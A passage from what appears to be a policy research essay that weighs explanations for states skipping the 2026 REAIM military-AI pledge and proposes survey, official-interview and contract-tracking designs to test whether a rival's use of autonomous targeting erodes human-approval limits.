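Most American allies did not follow Washington. The Baltic states and Poland might have, since few countries depend more on American protection. They are also among those with most to fear from Russia, so either reason could explain why they did not endorse. Finland also fears Russia, but it endorsed. It has a large army of its own, which hints that dependence on Washington may have mattered more than fear of Moscow, but one country is weak evidence.

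A list of the states that endorsed the 2024 text would help here, because the United States was one of them. If Estonia also endorsed it and then stayed away in 2026, it changed course at the same time as the United States. If Estonia had already dropped out in 2024, it did so before the United States and was not following it.

Other explanations don't involve rivals. Waldersee reported strain between the United States and Europe, and *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that some governments were uneasy about principles that had become more concrete. The REAIM text encourages each government, for example, to name an official to coordinate its work on military AI and to keep documentation throughout a system's life. This administrative work could put off a small defence ministry, although Malta and Iceland endorsed the text.

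RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) suggests that the process lost momentum when the summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026. It rejects the theory that newer UN resolutions on military AI drew governments away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored those resolutions. That shows the sponsors did not mean the two efforts to compete, but overworked diplomats might still have decided that one was enough.

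The later signatures provide a rough check on whether slow paperwork explains the absences. Five states signed in the first three weeks after the summit, and only five more in the next four months. If slow paperwork were the main problem, most of the missing states should have signed by the summer. A state's absence in July is therefore better evidence of reluctance than its absence in February, though some governments may have forgotten to sign.

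None of the missing states is known to have bought a forbidden weapon or renounced the earlier text. A researcher could first check which of the 24 attended the summit, because a government that sent a delegation and declined to sign made a decision, while one that never went may not have considered the question. Interviews with officials from the Baltic states and Poland would be especially useful if the interviewer also asked Finnish officials why their country signed.

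### A survey experiment with four questions in it

In most existing surveys, researchers tell Americans that a rival is developing a weapon and then ask whether they want the US to have it too. This mixes several of the mechanisms, because people who hear that China has built a weapon may also infer that it works and that war is closer. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described the general problem in 2018, which is that adding a detail to a story also changes what respondents assume about the things it leaves out.

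A better experiment would take place in states that have accepted a limit, such as Germany, Finland or South Korea. Every respondent would read that their government had promised that a person would approve each attack on people. The researchers would then vary four things separately:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival's use | It requires approval too | It attacks without approval |
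| The threat | War is very unlikely | War is likely within five years |
| Effectiveness | Dropping approval brings little advantage | Dropping approval wins many more fights |
| Other members' reaction | All have reaffirmed the limit | Several have dropped it |

This makes 16 versions of the story. If the rival's use raised support for dropping the limit even when the story fixed the threat and the weapon's effectiveness, fear and usefulness could not easily explain the increase. If other members' behaviour moved people most, imitation would be the better explanation. Researchers should also ask respondents afterwards how likely they think war is. If those who read about the rival's use of the weapon gave higher answers, the researchers would know that they had failed to separate the effect of that use from the effect of a greater perceived threat.

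A sample of 3,200 respondents would be large enough to detect shifts like the 15-point ones in the American polls. Each version would have only 200 readers, but half of the whole sample, 1,600 people, would read that the rival attacks without approval. Comparing that half with the other would reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points.

The condition for staying multiplies exposure by military gain, so the researchers mainly need to test whether the rival's use matters more when war is likely. If the rival's use adds 4 points to support for dropping the limit when war is unlikely and 12 points when it is likely, they need to detect a difference of 8 points. With 3,200 people, they would reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12,800 people.

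The same survey could measure dilution with one more question. After reading the story, respondents could judge whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is keeping the promise. If people who had read about the rival's weapon were more likely to answer yes, the rival's conduct would have loosened their idea of what the rule requires, even if they still supported it.

A survey of this kind could not show the effects of years of exposure, because each respondent reads only one paragraph. The normalisation that Bode and Huelss describe takes place over decades of training and purchasing.

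### Asking officials

Officials matter more than ordinary citizens here because they write the doctrine and sign the contracts. Researchers could give the same stories to members of parliament, military officers and legal advisers. The legal advisers would be especially useful for studying dilution. Researchers could ask them whether a particular drone design satisfies the rule, after telling half of them that a rival already uses something similar.

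The difficulty is sample size, because with 200 officials split into two groups, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be reliably detectable. Having each official judge several stories would help, although six answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of six people. The officials who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative, especially if serving officers need a superior's permission.

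Officials have more reason than ordinary respondents to guard their answers. A diplomat from a country that publicly supports a treaty may repeat the official line even in an anonymous survey. List experiments, which hide each person's answer, would reduce that problem. But they need larger samples than other surveys, and large samples of officials are hard to get. Like existing surveys of officials, this one could not show how respondents would act in office.

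### Before and after a known use

A third approach is to watch what member governments do after an outsider openly uses a forbidden weapon. Researchers would need a case with a known date and little doubt about what happened, and such cases are rare. They would collect each member's doctrine, weapons contracts and official statements from several years before and after that date. They would then compare members likely to fight the outsider with members that are not.

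Suppose that, before the event, 80 percent of new drone contracts in both groups require a person to approve each target. Afterwards, the share falls to 55 percent among exposed members and 75 percent among distant ones. The 5-point drop in the distant group might reflect imitation or cheaper technology. The additional 20-point drop among exposed members would have to come from something about their position.

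That something could still be fear alone if the outsider used the weapon while invading a neighbour. A friendly outsider would be a cleaner test. If the United States openly let drones choose human targets in a war far from Europe, the chance of a Russian attack on Norway would hardly change. If Norway then loosened its own restrictions over the next few years, that would point to imitation or to the practical demands of fighting beside American forces. Comparing Norway with a coalition member that rarely trains with Americans could help separate those two explanations.

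Researchers could also check whether members relaxed other rules at the same time. A government acting out of general fear should reconsider every limit on a useful weapon, while one responding to a rival's drones should reconsider mainly its limits on drones. Lithuania left the treaties on cluster munitions and landmines within a year of each other, which looks more like general fear. It has not left the ban on chemical weapons, but it probably sees little military use for them.

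Contracts respond slowly, and a drone Spain buys in 2028 may meet a requirement its army wrote in 2025, so researchers should date each decision from the first written requirement, not from delivery. People who classify the official statements should work from copies without dates or country names, so that they don't find more excuses after the event merely because they expect to.

This kind of tracking would miss an army's secret software settings and any restraint that leaves no trace, such as a minister's private decision to reject a weapon. Tender documents, training manuals and the number of drones assigned to each operator would give partial clues. An army that assigns 50 attack drones to one person has probably stopped expecting that person to examine every target, even if its doctrine requires this.

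The last column of the table of mechanisms will take longest to test, because the threat has to fall first. If relations with Russia improved and Finland rejoined the landmine treaty, that would be good evidence that it had left out of fear. If Finland stayed outside, the result would be harder to interpret, because by then it would have a factory and perhaps a million new mines, and it might keep them for reasons unrelated to why it left.
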